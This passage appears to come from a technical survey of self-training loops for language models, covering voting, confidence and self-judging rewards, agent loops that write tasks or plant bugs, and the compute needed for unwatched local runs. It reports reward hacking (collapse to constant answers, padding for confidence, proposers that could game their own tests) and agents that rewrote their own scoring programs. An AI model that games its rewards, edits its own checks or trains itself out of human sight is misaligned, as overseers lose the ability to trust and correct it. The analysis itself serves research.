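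*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) points out that R-Zero cannot distinguish an easy question from one that the solver consistently gets wrong, since all ten answers agree in both cases. It therefore scores each question with three solvers: a Qwen solver, the same solver with more random sampling, and a smaller Llama model. Each solver answers ten times, and its most common answer is kept. The disagreement reward is the entropy of the three kept answers, a measure of how spread out they are, divided by its maximum. It is 0 if all three match, about 0.58 if two match, and 1 if all differ.

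If both Qwen solvers answered A every time and the Llama model answered B every time, the answers from R-Zero's own solver would all agree, so the proposer would get no reward. The new version would give a disagreement reward of 0.58 and count half of it toward the proposer's total, alongside the usual uncertainty term.

The resulting solver averaged 1.34 points higher than R-Zero on three sets of competition problems and 0.60 lower on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But it benefited from an extra round of proposer training, and the method takes about three times as many GPU-hours. Selvendran and Zhang ran only that one round, so they could not test whether disagreement delays the later decline. The solver still trains on majority-vote labels, so the change affects which questions it practises on but doesn't directly correct wrong answers.

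### Voting on questions that already exist

The same majority vote can train a model on questions that people wrote but did not answer, as in TTRL. The method's large gain on AIME 2024 is surprising because the majority answers it used as labels were correct for only 37 percent of the questions at the start of training.

Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call a "lucky hit", in which an attempt gets the right reward even though the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7 but the vote picks 3 as the label. An attempt that answered 12 matches neither, so it correctly earns 0. The untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of the total. Most wrong attempts therefore got the right reward, and 92 percent of all rewards were correct even though most labels were not.

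The 92 percent figure makes the training signal look better than it is. GRPO weights rewarded attempts most heavily when they are rare. If 10 of 64 attempts match a wrong label, each of those ten gets 5.4 times the weight of each of the other 54, which makes the wrong answer more likely and any correct attempt less likely. Lucky hits explain how the method discourages scattered mistakes, but the vote still has to be right often enough for correct answers to become more likely.

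Other results suggest that TTRL does more than copy the vote. On AMC, a set of competition problems, a 1.5B model's average score after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote score before training. The same model gained 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but only 16.8 on the hardest, as expected if the votes are more accurate on easier questions. However, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that gains from label-free training can also come from test questions that were already in the training text.

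Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used essentially the same voting reward to train a 7B Qwen model on about 17,400 competition problems. Its accuracy on other tests roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. A copy trained on the true answers kept improving. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward under the voting rule, because identical answers always agree.

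*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3B model trained on science questions for 846 steps with a voting reward. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All of its attempts ended in 0, so they all earned the full reward. The model could evidently still do the reasoning, but training had led it to answer 0 regardless of the result.

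The loop's own reward gives no warning of failure, which is worrying for an unwatched run. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the reward shot up just as accuracy fell, so someone who saw only the reward curve would think training was going well. Two remedies bring back a check from outside the model. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of questions with known answers and stopping when the score on it drops. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and uses external tools to check the votes.

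R-Zero has some protection against this kind of gaming. If its solver answered 0 to everything, all ten answers would agree and the data gate would reject every question. Its pseudo-labels also stay fixed for the 15 steps of solver training, so the solver can't change what counts as correct by changing its votes. Neither safeguard helps when a wrong answer wins with three to seven of the ten votes.

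### Confidence as the reward

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, but a language model's confidence can be measured for any text, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AZR, used confidence as the only reward in a method called Intuitor, described in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*.

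Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next token and a perfectly even spread over all tokens:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(even spread ‖ model's probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a toy vocabulary of two tokens, it is 0 when the model gives each a probability of 50 percent, 0.51 at 90 and 10 percent, and 1.61 at 99 and 1 percent. The score does not depend on whether the final answer is correct. Intuitor replaces the reward in GRPO with this score, so training favours the attempts the model generated with the most certainty.

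The team trained small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. The table gives percentages for the 3B model.

| 3B model's reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

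A model trained with self-certainty scores a few points lower on mathematics than models trained with the other two rewards. It does clearly better on two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval, although it was trained only on mathematics. Zhao, Kang and colleagues think that rewarding every token, not only the final answer, encourages the model to write out its reasoning more fully.

Some of this improvement is probably better formatting. The 1.5B model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2 percent to 71.1 percent with training, but the first score was so low because the model produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt. It cannot have learned that much mathematics from its own confidence. *No Free Lunch* (2025), which tested three internal rewards on several models, found that the early gains came mainly from following instructions better, and that reasoning improved only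 a little. Most of the models started to perform worse after about 20 steps.

Confidence is also easy to inflate. In one Intuitor experiment, a frozen copy of the base model calculated the rewards. After about 100 updates, the model in training began to append a second problem, already solved, to its answers. The answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so predictable text raises the score even if it has nothing to do with the question.

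This did not happen when the scorer's weights changed along with the model's, and the team concluded that an up-to-date scorer prevents such exploitation. It may only delay the problem. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) notes that performance deteriorates as training on self-certainty continues, and tries to slow this by rewarding only some of the confident answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared voting and confidence rewards and found the same rise and fall in both.

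### The model as judge

For essays, advice and conversation, a loop can have a model grade each response. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues showed that the grader can be the model in training. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading, all based on human data. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the model in training wrote four responses and graded each one three times on a five-point scale.

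The best and worst of the four became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The new model then produced the pairs for the next round.

The model improved at both answering and grading. With GPT-4 as the judge, its responses beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.94 percent of the time after the initial training on human examples and 20.44 percent after two rounds of self-grading. Its agreement with human rankings of responses rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent. However, average response length grew from 1,092 to 2,552 over the same period, and automatic graders are known to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might explain part of the gain and left open whether reward hacking had occurred. They also preferred the later models in their own blind comparison on 50 prompts, which is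 some evidence of real progress. The model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.27 to 57.70 percent.

A model can learn to get higher grades from a judge through style instead of substance, and the grades stop being informative once the judge can no longer recognize improvements in the model's responses. Two projects from 2026 try to get around these problems in opposite ways.

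Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, remove the judge. Their proposer writes a request together with a hint, and the solver first responds without seeing the hint. The loop then calculates how much less likely the solver would have been to write that same response if it had seen the hint:

hint reward = average over tokens of (log probability without the hint − log probability with it)

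If the hint halves the probability of every token, the reward is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the hint adds no new information, the reward is close to 0. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for hints that would have changed the solver's response. To train the solver, DPO treats the response written with the hint as the better one, so that the model learns to write that way without the hint.

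The weakness is that the formula measures change, not improvement. A misleading hint can make the original response less likely, just as a good one can, and nothing in the loop would reveal that the new response is worse. The paper's mathematical guarantee depends on such mistakes being rare. The method also guards against several other ways of gaming the score. Hints lose reward for every character beyond 200, and near-duplicate requests lose reward as in R-Zero. The solver trains only on the lower-scoring half of the pairs, since a very high score may mean the hint gave away the answer.

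After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for an 8B Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for an 8B Llama model. The Qwen model's clearest gain was on AIME 2025, from 7.19 to 12.40 percent, even though less than a tenth of its training pairs were mathematical. Its conversation score fell slightly. The gains in the averages were modest, but R-Zero lowered both averages in the same tests.

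*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The solver's reward is the judge's score, and the proposer's reward is higher when the solver scores badly. The judge learns from pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the loop produced it, since training on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes. In one kind of pair, the solver's response counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer. In the other, a response that the models built up from smaller subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

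J-Zero improved in each of ten iterations, with no sign of levelling off. The 4B Qwen model rose from 44.91 to 54.38 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.58 to 20.81 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, scores stopped improving after about three iterations, at 52.72 on checkable tasks and 16.37 on open-ended ones. Training the judge helps, especially on open-ended tasks.

But the frozen version already achieved most of the improvement, 7.81 of 9.47 points on checkable tasks and 6.79 of 11.23 on the others. The judge in both versions began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B model that another team had trained to score responses. The "zero data" in the title doesn't count what that judge had learned about people's preferences. R-Zero and G-Zero had no such help. J-Zero is the most successful of these loops, but it also uses the most outside knowledge.

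The assumptions behind its training pairs did not always hold either. Chu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two responses in each pair. The solver's response beat the proposer's 87.9 percent of the time at first and about 66 percent later, as the tasks became harder. The response built from subtasks won only 21.1 percent of the time in the first iteration, so nearly four in five of those pairs taught the judge to prefer the worse response. From the fourth iteration on, it won more than half the time, and later 70 to 80 percent. The loop's own scores could not have revealed the early mistakes, because the judge that produced the scores was learning from the mislabelled pairs.

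## Loops that practise acting with tools

In the loops described so far, the model receives a question and writes one answer. An agent works in many steps and sees the result of each before choosing the next. To exchange an item for an online shop's customer, for example, it has to find the account, look up the order, check the stock and change a record in a database. Since mid-2025, several groups have built self-training loops for this kind of work. These loops matter for unwatched runs because the model practises changing things in a computer system, where mistakes have consequences.

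### What a many-step task needs

A multi-step task needs an environment, meaning the database, website or code repository that the agent acts on. The training program has to reset this environment between rollouts so that each starts from the same state. The program also needs a test of the outcome, because agents can reach the same correct result by different routes.

Agents that work through a command line often run their own tests to decide whether they have finished. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) points out that a pass can mean either that the solution is correct or that the test missed an error. A loop that rewarded any pass would reinforce undetected errors as well as correct solutions.

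The reward usually comes only at the end of a task, so rewards are rare when tasks are long. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time and one wrong step ruins the task. It will finish a fifteen-step task about 21 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, it will finish about once in 210 attempts, so a group of eight attempts will nearly always contain eight failures and give GRPO no training signal. When an attempt does succeed, the reward also reinforces any unnecessary steps it took.

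### Writing a task together with its test

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had Llama-3.1-8B write its own tasks in four environments: a set of calculation tools, a collection of synthetic web pages, a shop's customer service desk and an airline's. The model first tries out the tools to learn what is possible. It then writes four things:

- an instruction in ordinary language
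- a checking function in Python, which returns success or failure
- a sample solution
- three failure cases, meaning attempts that should not pass

The prompt for the shop includes a worked example in which a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, using a particular credit card, and to cancel another order. When the agent has finished, the checking function looks up both orders. It returns success only if the first order shows a single exchange with the right items and card, and the second order's status is "cancelled". It does not check what the agent said to the customer.

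Before a task enters training, a program resets the environment and runs all the code. The sample solution must pass the checking function, which shows that the task is possible, and the failure cases must fail it. If something goes wrong, the model receives the error message and can revise the task.

Few tasks pass this data gate. When it required only a checking function that ran, 47.7 percent of the shop tasks passed. Also requiring a sample solution that passed the check reduced this to 9.5 percent, and adding the failure cases reduced it to 5.2 percent.

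One of the researchers read through attempts to see what the requirements achieved. With only a checking function, many attempts failed because the task was impossible, such as returning an order that didn't exist. Requiring a sample solution as well removed many of these tasks but favoured checking functions so lenient that an agent could sometimes pass by doing nothing. Adding the failure cases eliminated these false successes. Many attempts still failed because the instruction left out something essential, such as which of several orders to return.

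Training on successful attempts at 800 such tasks raised the model's average success rate on existing benchmark tasks from 12.0 to 23.5 percent. More than three-fifths of this gain came from web browsing, where the success rate rose from 16.2 to 44.9 percent. The airline score rose only from 2.5 to 4.2 percent. An earlier method, in which the same model proposed tasks without exploring first and judged the attempts itself, reached an average of 12.9 percent.

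The main experiment ran the self-training loop only once, and the untrained model generated all the tasks. In the calculation environment, Zhou and colleagues also tried updating the model continually as it practised. Success reached 43.2 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for the simpler method, but in a poorly tuned GRPO run it fell suddenly to zero.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model damage real software and then repair it. They started from Code World Model, Meta's open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, using a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Each environment is a Docker image, a package containing a code repository and everything needed to run it. The model gets no instructions for running the repository's tests.

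One round goes as follows:

1. As the proposer, the model explores the repository, selects tests that pass, and writes a script to run them and another to read the results.
2. It breaks the code, either by deleting large pieces or by undoing past changes that it finds in the repository's history.
3. It deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the damage, and saves these changes in a separate file.
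4. A program checks the bug. Enough tests must pass on the original code and fail on the broken code, and weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. The program also restores the damaged files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass again.
5. As the solver, the model receives the broken code, without the history that would reveal the original. Its instructions show the missing tests as a statement of what the code should do.
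6. The program puts the original test files back, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise.

A failed repair often leaves the code broken in a new way, and the loop can use the new bug as another task. Wei and colleagues allow this only once per original bug, because further rounds would probably repeat existing bugs.

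If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, then:

proposer's reward = −1 if the bug fails the checks, −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.775, and one that it repairs in seven earns −0.575. For valid bugs, this reward is 1.8 times AZR's learnability reward, minus 0.8, so with eight attempts both rewards have their highest average at the same success rate.

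Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro. The model stayed ahead on both benchmarks of a version trained in the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. This is strong evidence that self-written tasks can replace human ones in software repair, where running tests gives a fairly reliable check.

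As with AZR, the difficulty reward contributed little. Giving the proposer the same reward for every valid bug worked almost as well. Human-written instructions made a clearer difference. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Prompts that asked for large deletions and reversals of past changes worked better.

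This practice takes a lot of computing. A standard run used 512 H100 graphics processors, 448 of them just to produce rollouts. Zhou and colleagues used eight A100s. For each environment, generating tasks and attempts took 32 to 56 hours, while training took three hours.

### How a proposer could win without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues also explain why they would not let such a loop run indefinitely. In chess, a player can only keep winning by playing well. A proposer that writes tests can instead get the best possible average reward by writing a test that passes at random, at exactly the rate that earns the most. The solver can do nothing to improve its results on such a test.

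Requiring the test to give the same result each time would not be enough. The proposer could calculate the result from the text of the solver's code. Each solution would then always pass or always fail, but which solutions pass would be effectively random. The proposer could also hide random failures in the program itself and make the code too confusing for the solver to find them.

A proposer with less freedom could still get stuck on one kind of task. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits. The difficulty stays ideal, but the solver learns little besides long multiplication.

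These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues think that even a very capable proposer might miss them if it didn't understand its own situation. They recommend using a wide variety of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. The strategies are worrying for unwatched runs because the proposer's reward and the apparent difficulty of the tasks would both look ideal.

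### Four other designs

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends R-Zero's voting loop by giving the proposer and the solver a Python interpreter. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call functions. Its proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents on questions that the proposer builds from Wikipedia passages. The proposer in *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also draws questions from documents, which the solver can't see, but SPICE uses no tools.

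| | Agent0 | Tool-R0 | Dr. Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Solver's tools | Python interpreter | Invented for each task | Search engine | None |
| Source of tasks | The proposer | The proposer, given a topic and the number of tools and calls | The proposer, using Wikipedia | The proposer, using documents |
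| Verifier | Majority vote | Comparison with the proposer's call | Comparison with the proposer's answer | Comparison with an answer from the document |
| Outside material | Code sandbox | Topics and task settings | Wikipedia and a search engine | 20,000 documents |
| Average score (%) | Mathematics: 49.2 → 58.2 | Function calling: 24.9 → 47.8 | Question answering: 13.4 → 32.6 | Mathematics and general reasoning: 35.8 → 44.9 |

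The gains are not directly comparable because the tests and starting models differ. Tool-R0's five separate scores average 47.3, slightly less than the 47.8 the paper reports.

Much of the improvement in Agent0 and Dr. Zero comes from having the tool. In Agent0's tests, the untrained 8B model scored 53.2 in mathematics once it had the interpreter, so training added 5.0 of the 9.0 points gained. In Dr. Zero's tests, the untrained model scored 27.0 when it received retrieved passages with each question, so training and a more active way of searching together added 5.6 of the 19.2 points gained.

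Agent0's solver can calculate with an interpreter, but its reward still comes from a vote among its own answers. Xia and colleagues therefore give less weight to questions on which those answers disagree. The quality of the tasks was also crucial, because with an untrained proposer the mathematics score ended at 46.8, lower than before training.

In Tool-R0, a program compares the solver's call with a reference call, giving partial credit for the right function, argument names and values. Tool-R0 never runs the tools it invents, so the model practises writing precise calls but not dealing with the results. The proposer also gets a higher reward if the request contains every important value in the reference call, which addresses the missing information that spoiled many of Zhou and colleagues' tasks.

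Acikgoz and colleagues found that the two roles needed separate weights, as sharing them lowered the average from 47.8 to 30.4. This can't be a general rule, because Wei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both got good results using one model for both roles. A 3B model started 19 points ahead of the 1.5B model but finished barely above it, at 48.5. The loop seems to bring smaller models up to a level that the larger one had nearly reached already.

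The main difficulty in Dr. Zero was the amount of computation needed to evaluate the proposer's questions. Standard GRPO would have the proposer write four questions from each starting passage and the solver attempt each one four times, for a total of 20 rollouts. Yue and colleagues have the proposer write one question and the solver attempt it five times, for a total of six. They then compare the question's reward with those of other questions that need the same number of search steps.

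Dr. Zero's 3B model averaged 32.6 percent, nearly matching the 32.7 percent of Search-R1, a search agent trained on human questions. Dr. Zero did better on questions that need one fact, averaging 46.7 percent against 40.8, but worse on questions that combine several facts, averaging 22.0 percent against 26.6. Human questions were still better training for questions that take many steps to answer.

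SPICE helps explain why outside material is useful, although it is not an agent loop. With the 4B model, the loop scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. A document gives the proposer an answer that the solver has to work out. In the bug-planting loop, the original code provides that answer. Agent0 has no such source, so it needs a vote.

### Rewarding tools only when they help

Agent0's proposer earns extra when the solver calls the interpreter, up to four times per question. Average calls per question rose from 1.65 to 2.60 over three rounds, but a call can earn this reward without being useful. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, addressed this in October 2026 with Marvo, a loop that practises answering questions about images with Python tools. Its proposer earns a margin reward:

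margin reward = success rate with tools − success rate without tools

If the solver answers a question correctly 75 percent of the time with tools and 25 percent without them, the proposer's reward is 0.5. If tools make no difference, the reward is zero.

After three rounds, a 7B Qwen model's overall score rose from 36.6 to 43.7. The same model reached 42.2 with R-Zero's reward, so the margin reward added only 1.5 points. The paper describes the overall score as the mean of seven benchmarks, but the printed scores average 44.7 before training and 52.7 after, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Nearly half of the total improvement came from one mathematics test. On TIR-Bench, which requires an agent to manipulate images, the score rose from 17.1 to 21.7.

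The margin reward is highest for questions that the solver always gets right with tools and never without them. But Marvo's data gate discards these questions, because the solver never fails on them with tools. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that learning stalls if the loop settles in this state.

### What people still supply

All of these loops start with something besides a model. Zhou and colleagues used existing tools and databases. The bug-planting loop depends on repositories whose code and tests people wrote, so the missing tests that its solver reads to find out what the program should do are usually human work. Tool-R0 needs the least material, but people still chose its topics and the format of its tasks. Marvo used 42,124 images and started from a model already trained in tool use.

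Much of this material is easy to obtain. Once a copy of Wikipedia or a folder of Docker images is on a private disk, a loop can use it without further contact with the outside world. This makes the sandbox, which keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the computer, especially important. Xia and colleagues confine all code to a sandbox. They also note that their loop runs without direct human oversight, and recommend continuous monitoring in future deployments.

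### Whether the skill carries over

All of these projects tested their models on tasks from outside the loop, and most found some transfer. The bug-repair result is the most convincing, because the model had practised only from tests and then solved issues described in ordinary language. Tool-R0's model also improved on five benchmarks with tools it had not invented. In both cases, though, the new tasks required the same kind of action as the practice tasks.

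SPICE shows that a model can improve most in the field its practice documents come from. Before training, the 4B model averaged 40.3 in mathematics and 27.9 in general reasoning. Practice on mathematical documents raised these scores to 53.4 and 29.8, while practice on general documents raised them to 44.4 and 37.0.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether practice in several environments adds up. A model trained on tasks from all four averaged 23.0 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for four models that each practised in one. When they looked at what the models had learned, they found mostly local knowledge, such as how a hotel-booking function expects its inputs, or that an agent should ask for a customer's email and postcode before opening an account. They conclude that improving an agent's general ability is still an open problem. (Whether practice at acting gives a model goals of its own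 is a separate question.)

More attempts at the same tasks didn't solve this either. With 200 calculation tasks, they improved the model's success on those tasks but slightly lowered its score on the outside test. With 800, they improved both.

If most of the skill is local, it makes sense to train a personal agent on its own daily work. Chen and colleagues class such updates separately from self-play. The user supplies the tasks, so the agent doesn't choose what to practise, even if it updates its weights without anyone watching. It would become a self-training loop if it also wrote its own exercises, but it would need a resettable copy of its environment to practise in, because it can't undo a real email or payment before the next attempt.

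## Changing the weights on privately owned hardware

A self-training loop has to update the model's weights at the end of every turn. Some research groups do this on hundreds of processors, but a private user may have a single graphics card. The card's memory is usually a tighter limit than its speed, because the user can wait for a slow run but can't start one that needs too much memory.

### Memory for a 7B model

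A graphics processor, or GPU, works quickly only on data that fits in its own memory. High-end consumer cards have 24 or 32 GB, but Zhao and colleagues trained AZR on A800s, data-centre cards with up to 80 GB each.

Models usually store each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so seven billion weights take 14 GB. Retraining the model takes more memory because the training program must also store the gradient, which gives the direction of change for each weight. Adam, the usual update method, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step.

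| What has to fit in memory | Bytes per weight | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| More precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights because each update is so small. AZR's step size is one millionth, and Adam moves a weight by roughly that much per step. Near 0.02, an ordinary size for a weight, neighbouring numbers in the common 16-bit format are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding would erase the update, while in the 32-bit copy small updates can add up.

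Rollouts also take memory, because while a model writes, the GPU stores intermediate values for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. For Qwen2.5-7B these take about 57 kilobytes per token, so 64 responses of 2,000 tokens, generated at the same time, need about 7 GB. Full retraining of a 7B model therefore needs more memory than one A800 has, but it fits on four, as in the original 7B run. Some programs can move Adam's averages to the computer's ordinary memory, but this slows training considerably.

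### How an adapter works

An adapter avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. A language model consists mainly of large matrices, or grids of weights. Where the original model uses a matrix W, the adapted model uses:

W + BA

Training leaves W frozen and changes only B and A, two much smaller matrices. For example, one of the matrices in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, or 12.8 million weights. For a rank-8 adapter on this matrix, B has 3,584 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 3,584 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, but B and A together contain only 57,344 numbers, less than 0.5% of the number in W. B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

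Full retraining can change the 12.8 million weights in any way, while BA can only combine eight patterns of change. A higher rank allows more patterns but takes more memory.

With rank-8 adapters on all the large matrices in its layers, Qwen2.5-7B has about 20 million trainable numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.3 GB, compared with 112 GB for training all the weights. The frozen weights need no gradients or averages, and a program can compress them to 4 bits each. That comes to about 3.5 GB for 7 billion weights, though the real figure is somewhat higher because Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion and some parts usually stay at 16 bits. Rollouts and the intermediate results of training take a few more gigabytes, so the whole loop fits on a 24 GB card.

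After training, the user can add BA to W, which leaves the model the same size, or keep the adapter as a separate file of about 40 MB. Saving the adapter after each of 500 steps would take 20 GB, while 500 copies of the whole model would take 7,000 GB. Someone who wasn't watching the run could use the saved adapters to test every stage of it later. Adapters also suit loops like R-Zero, in which the proposer and the solver have separate weights, because two adapters can share one frozen model.

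Zhao and colleagues retrained all of the weights, however. Their results don't show how much of AZR's improvement an adapter would have achieved.

### How much computing a run takes

To generate one token, a model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so generating D tokens with N weights takes about 2ND operations. Training on the same tokens takes about 6ND, because the program runs the model over the text again (2ND) and then works backwards through it to find the gradients (4ND). With an adapter, the backward part takes only about half as many operations, since the program doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. This reduces the operations needed for training by about a third, a much smaller saving than the one in memory.

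In AZR's published settings, a run has 500 steps, and each step trains on 384 responses, 64 for each of the six combinations of role and task type. Zhao and colleagues cap responses at 8,096 tokens. If the average response is 2,000 tokens, the run trains on 384 million tokens. For a model with 7 billion weights, at 8 operations per weight per token, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This leaves out the eight extra attempts that measure how hard each new task is. If all 192 proposals in a step pass the checks, these attempts add 1,536 responses. The model generates five times as many tokens in total, but it doesn't train on the extra tokens, so the computation only doubles.

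The table converts the estimates into time and money. Its figures rest on two assumptions, which readers can replace with their own: a consumer card sustains 40 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of the nominal speed of NVIDIA's RTX 4090, and rents for 50 cents an hour.

| Assumptions | Operations | Time on one card | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 responses per step, 2,000 tokens each | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days | $75 |
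| With the eight difficulty attempts per task | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 12 days | $150 |
| The same, with every response at the 8,096-token cap | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 50 days | $600 |

The table's middle row can be checked against the run time Wingard gives for the original, about 60 hours on four A800s. In that time, the cards could in theory perform 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. If the row is right, the run used about 16 percent of that capacity, which is plausible for a program that also has to execute Python and wait for the longest response in each batch. At the same efficiency, an RTX 4090 would need about 19 days instead of 12. Renting the card would cost about $230, while an owner would pay for roughly 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

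These figures depend on generating many responses at once. To produce a new token, the card has to read all the weights from its memory, and reading 14 GB takes about 14 thousandths of a second. Generating the run's 1.9 billion tokens one response at a time would take about ten months. With 64 responses at once, each reading of the weights produces 64 tokens, and the same work could take as little as five days. Spare memory speeds up generation by making room for more responses at once, which is another reason to compress the frozen weights.

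A local self-training run takes little computing by the standards of the field, and far less than the thresholds that laws use to single out powerful models. Pretraining a 7B model on 18 trillion tokens, the amount reported for Qwen2.5, takes about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, more than 17,000 times the middle estimate for such a run.

### Loops that hobbyists and small labs describe

People outside large companies have begun to build systems of this kind. The information about the following projects comes from their makers or promoters.

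Cat Game Research's *Alpha Kombat* (2026) describes a loop that runs on one workstation until somebody stops it. It trains a network of about 50 million weights, not a language model, to play the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* against itself, choosing among ten actions. A program records what each fighter did and how much damage it dealt and took. Once the program has collected 2,500 new records and at least two minutes have passed, the GPU trains an adapter while the games continue on the CPU. The program then merges the adapter into the model, and the players switch to the new weights at the next round.

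Cat Game Research selects which records the model learns from. It keeps all the records in which an action led to a hit, at full weight. It keeps a quarter of those in which the fighter got hurt, at a very low weight, to teach the model not to act in such situations. It discards records in which damage followed although the fighter did nothing.

Much of the engineering is meant to keep the loop running without supervision. A monitor restarts players that crash or make no progress for five minutes. Another check looks for collapse, in which the model stops fighting, produces useless records and then trains on them. This check depends on someone reading the program's log, where a warning appears if the fighters make contact in less than 1 percent of the records after the first cycle.

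By 25 October 2026 the loop had completed three cycles and collected 29,400 records. The page describes the result of each cycle as a "strictly newer policy", which isn't necessarily a better one. It also lists a training loss of 0.72, which measures how well the model reproduces the selected records, not whether the latest version would beat the first.

Danau5tin, in *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model receives a goal, such as teaching a small model a skill, and writes a complete training job with practice data, a scoring program and settings. In the inner loop, this job trains a Qwen model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The small model's result on a hidden test is the main part of the large model's reward, which is used to update the large model's rank-8 adapter.

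After about 1,750 such jobs, the large model had improved on a type of task it had never trained on. Its average reward on that task peaked at 0.545, compared with 0.399 for the untrained model. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, and the average later fell to 0.49. Part of the overall improvement came from choosing the larger of the two small models more often. Its share of jobs rose from 42 to 95 percent, and a stronger student tends to score higher whatever the quality of the teaching.

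This project was not fully local. Danau5tin trained the adapter through Tinker, a managed service, and trained the small models on rented GPUs. The company that runs Tinker could therefore have seen the outer loop. Anyone can now download the adapter.

Sina's *全民RSI时代来了* (2026), a reposted Chinese article that promotes a model called Naive-N0.5-Flash, describes several smaller experiments run at home. One hobbyist used a Mac with 24 GB of memory to make a 0.6B model talk like Zhen Huan, the heroine of a Chinese palace drama. The hobbyist wrote a page of instructions, and an AI agent did the rest. After the first round of training, the small model introduced itself as a different character, because 82 percent of the lines in the source script had no speaker's name. The agent filtered the data and trained the model again. It also found that an answer could score well just by mentioning the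 emperor, and corrected the scoring. The final score was 8.732, up from 8.451 before training.

Another hobbyist trained a 1.7B model to count characters, using reinforcement learning on a single card. Accuracy rose from 21.3 to 54.4 percent in nearly two hours without human input. Early on, the agent running the training noticed that the scoring program was rejecting many correct answers, and replaced it. The improvement is hard to interpret without knowing which program produced the first score. In both cases a person chose the skill to practise, and a model automated only the work of training. An agent that can repair the scoring program can also change what counts as success, which matters more when nobody reviews the repair.

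### Models that write their own study notes

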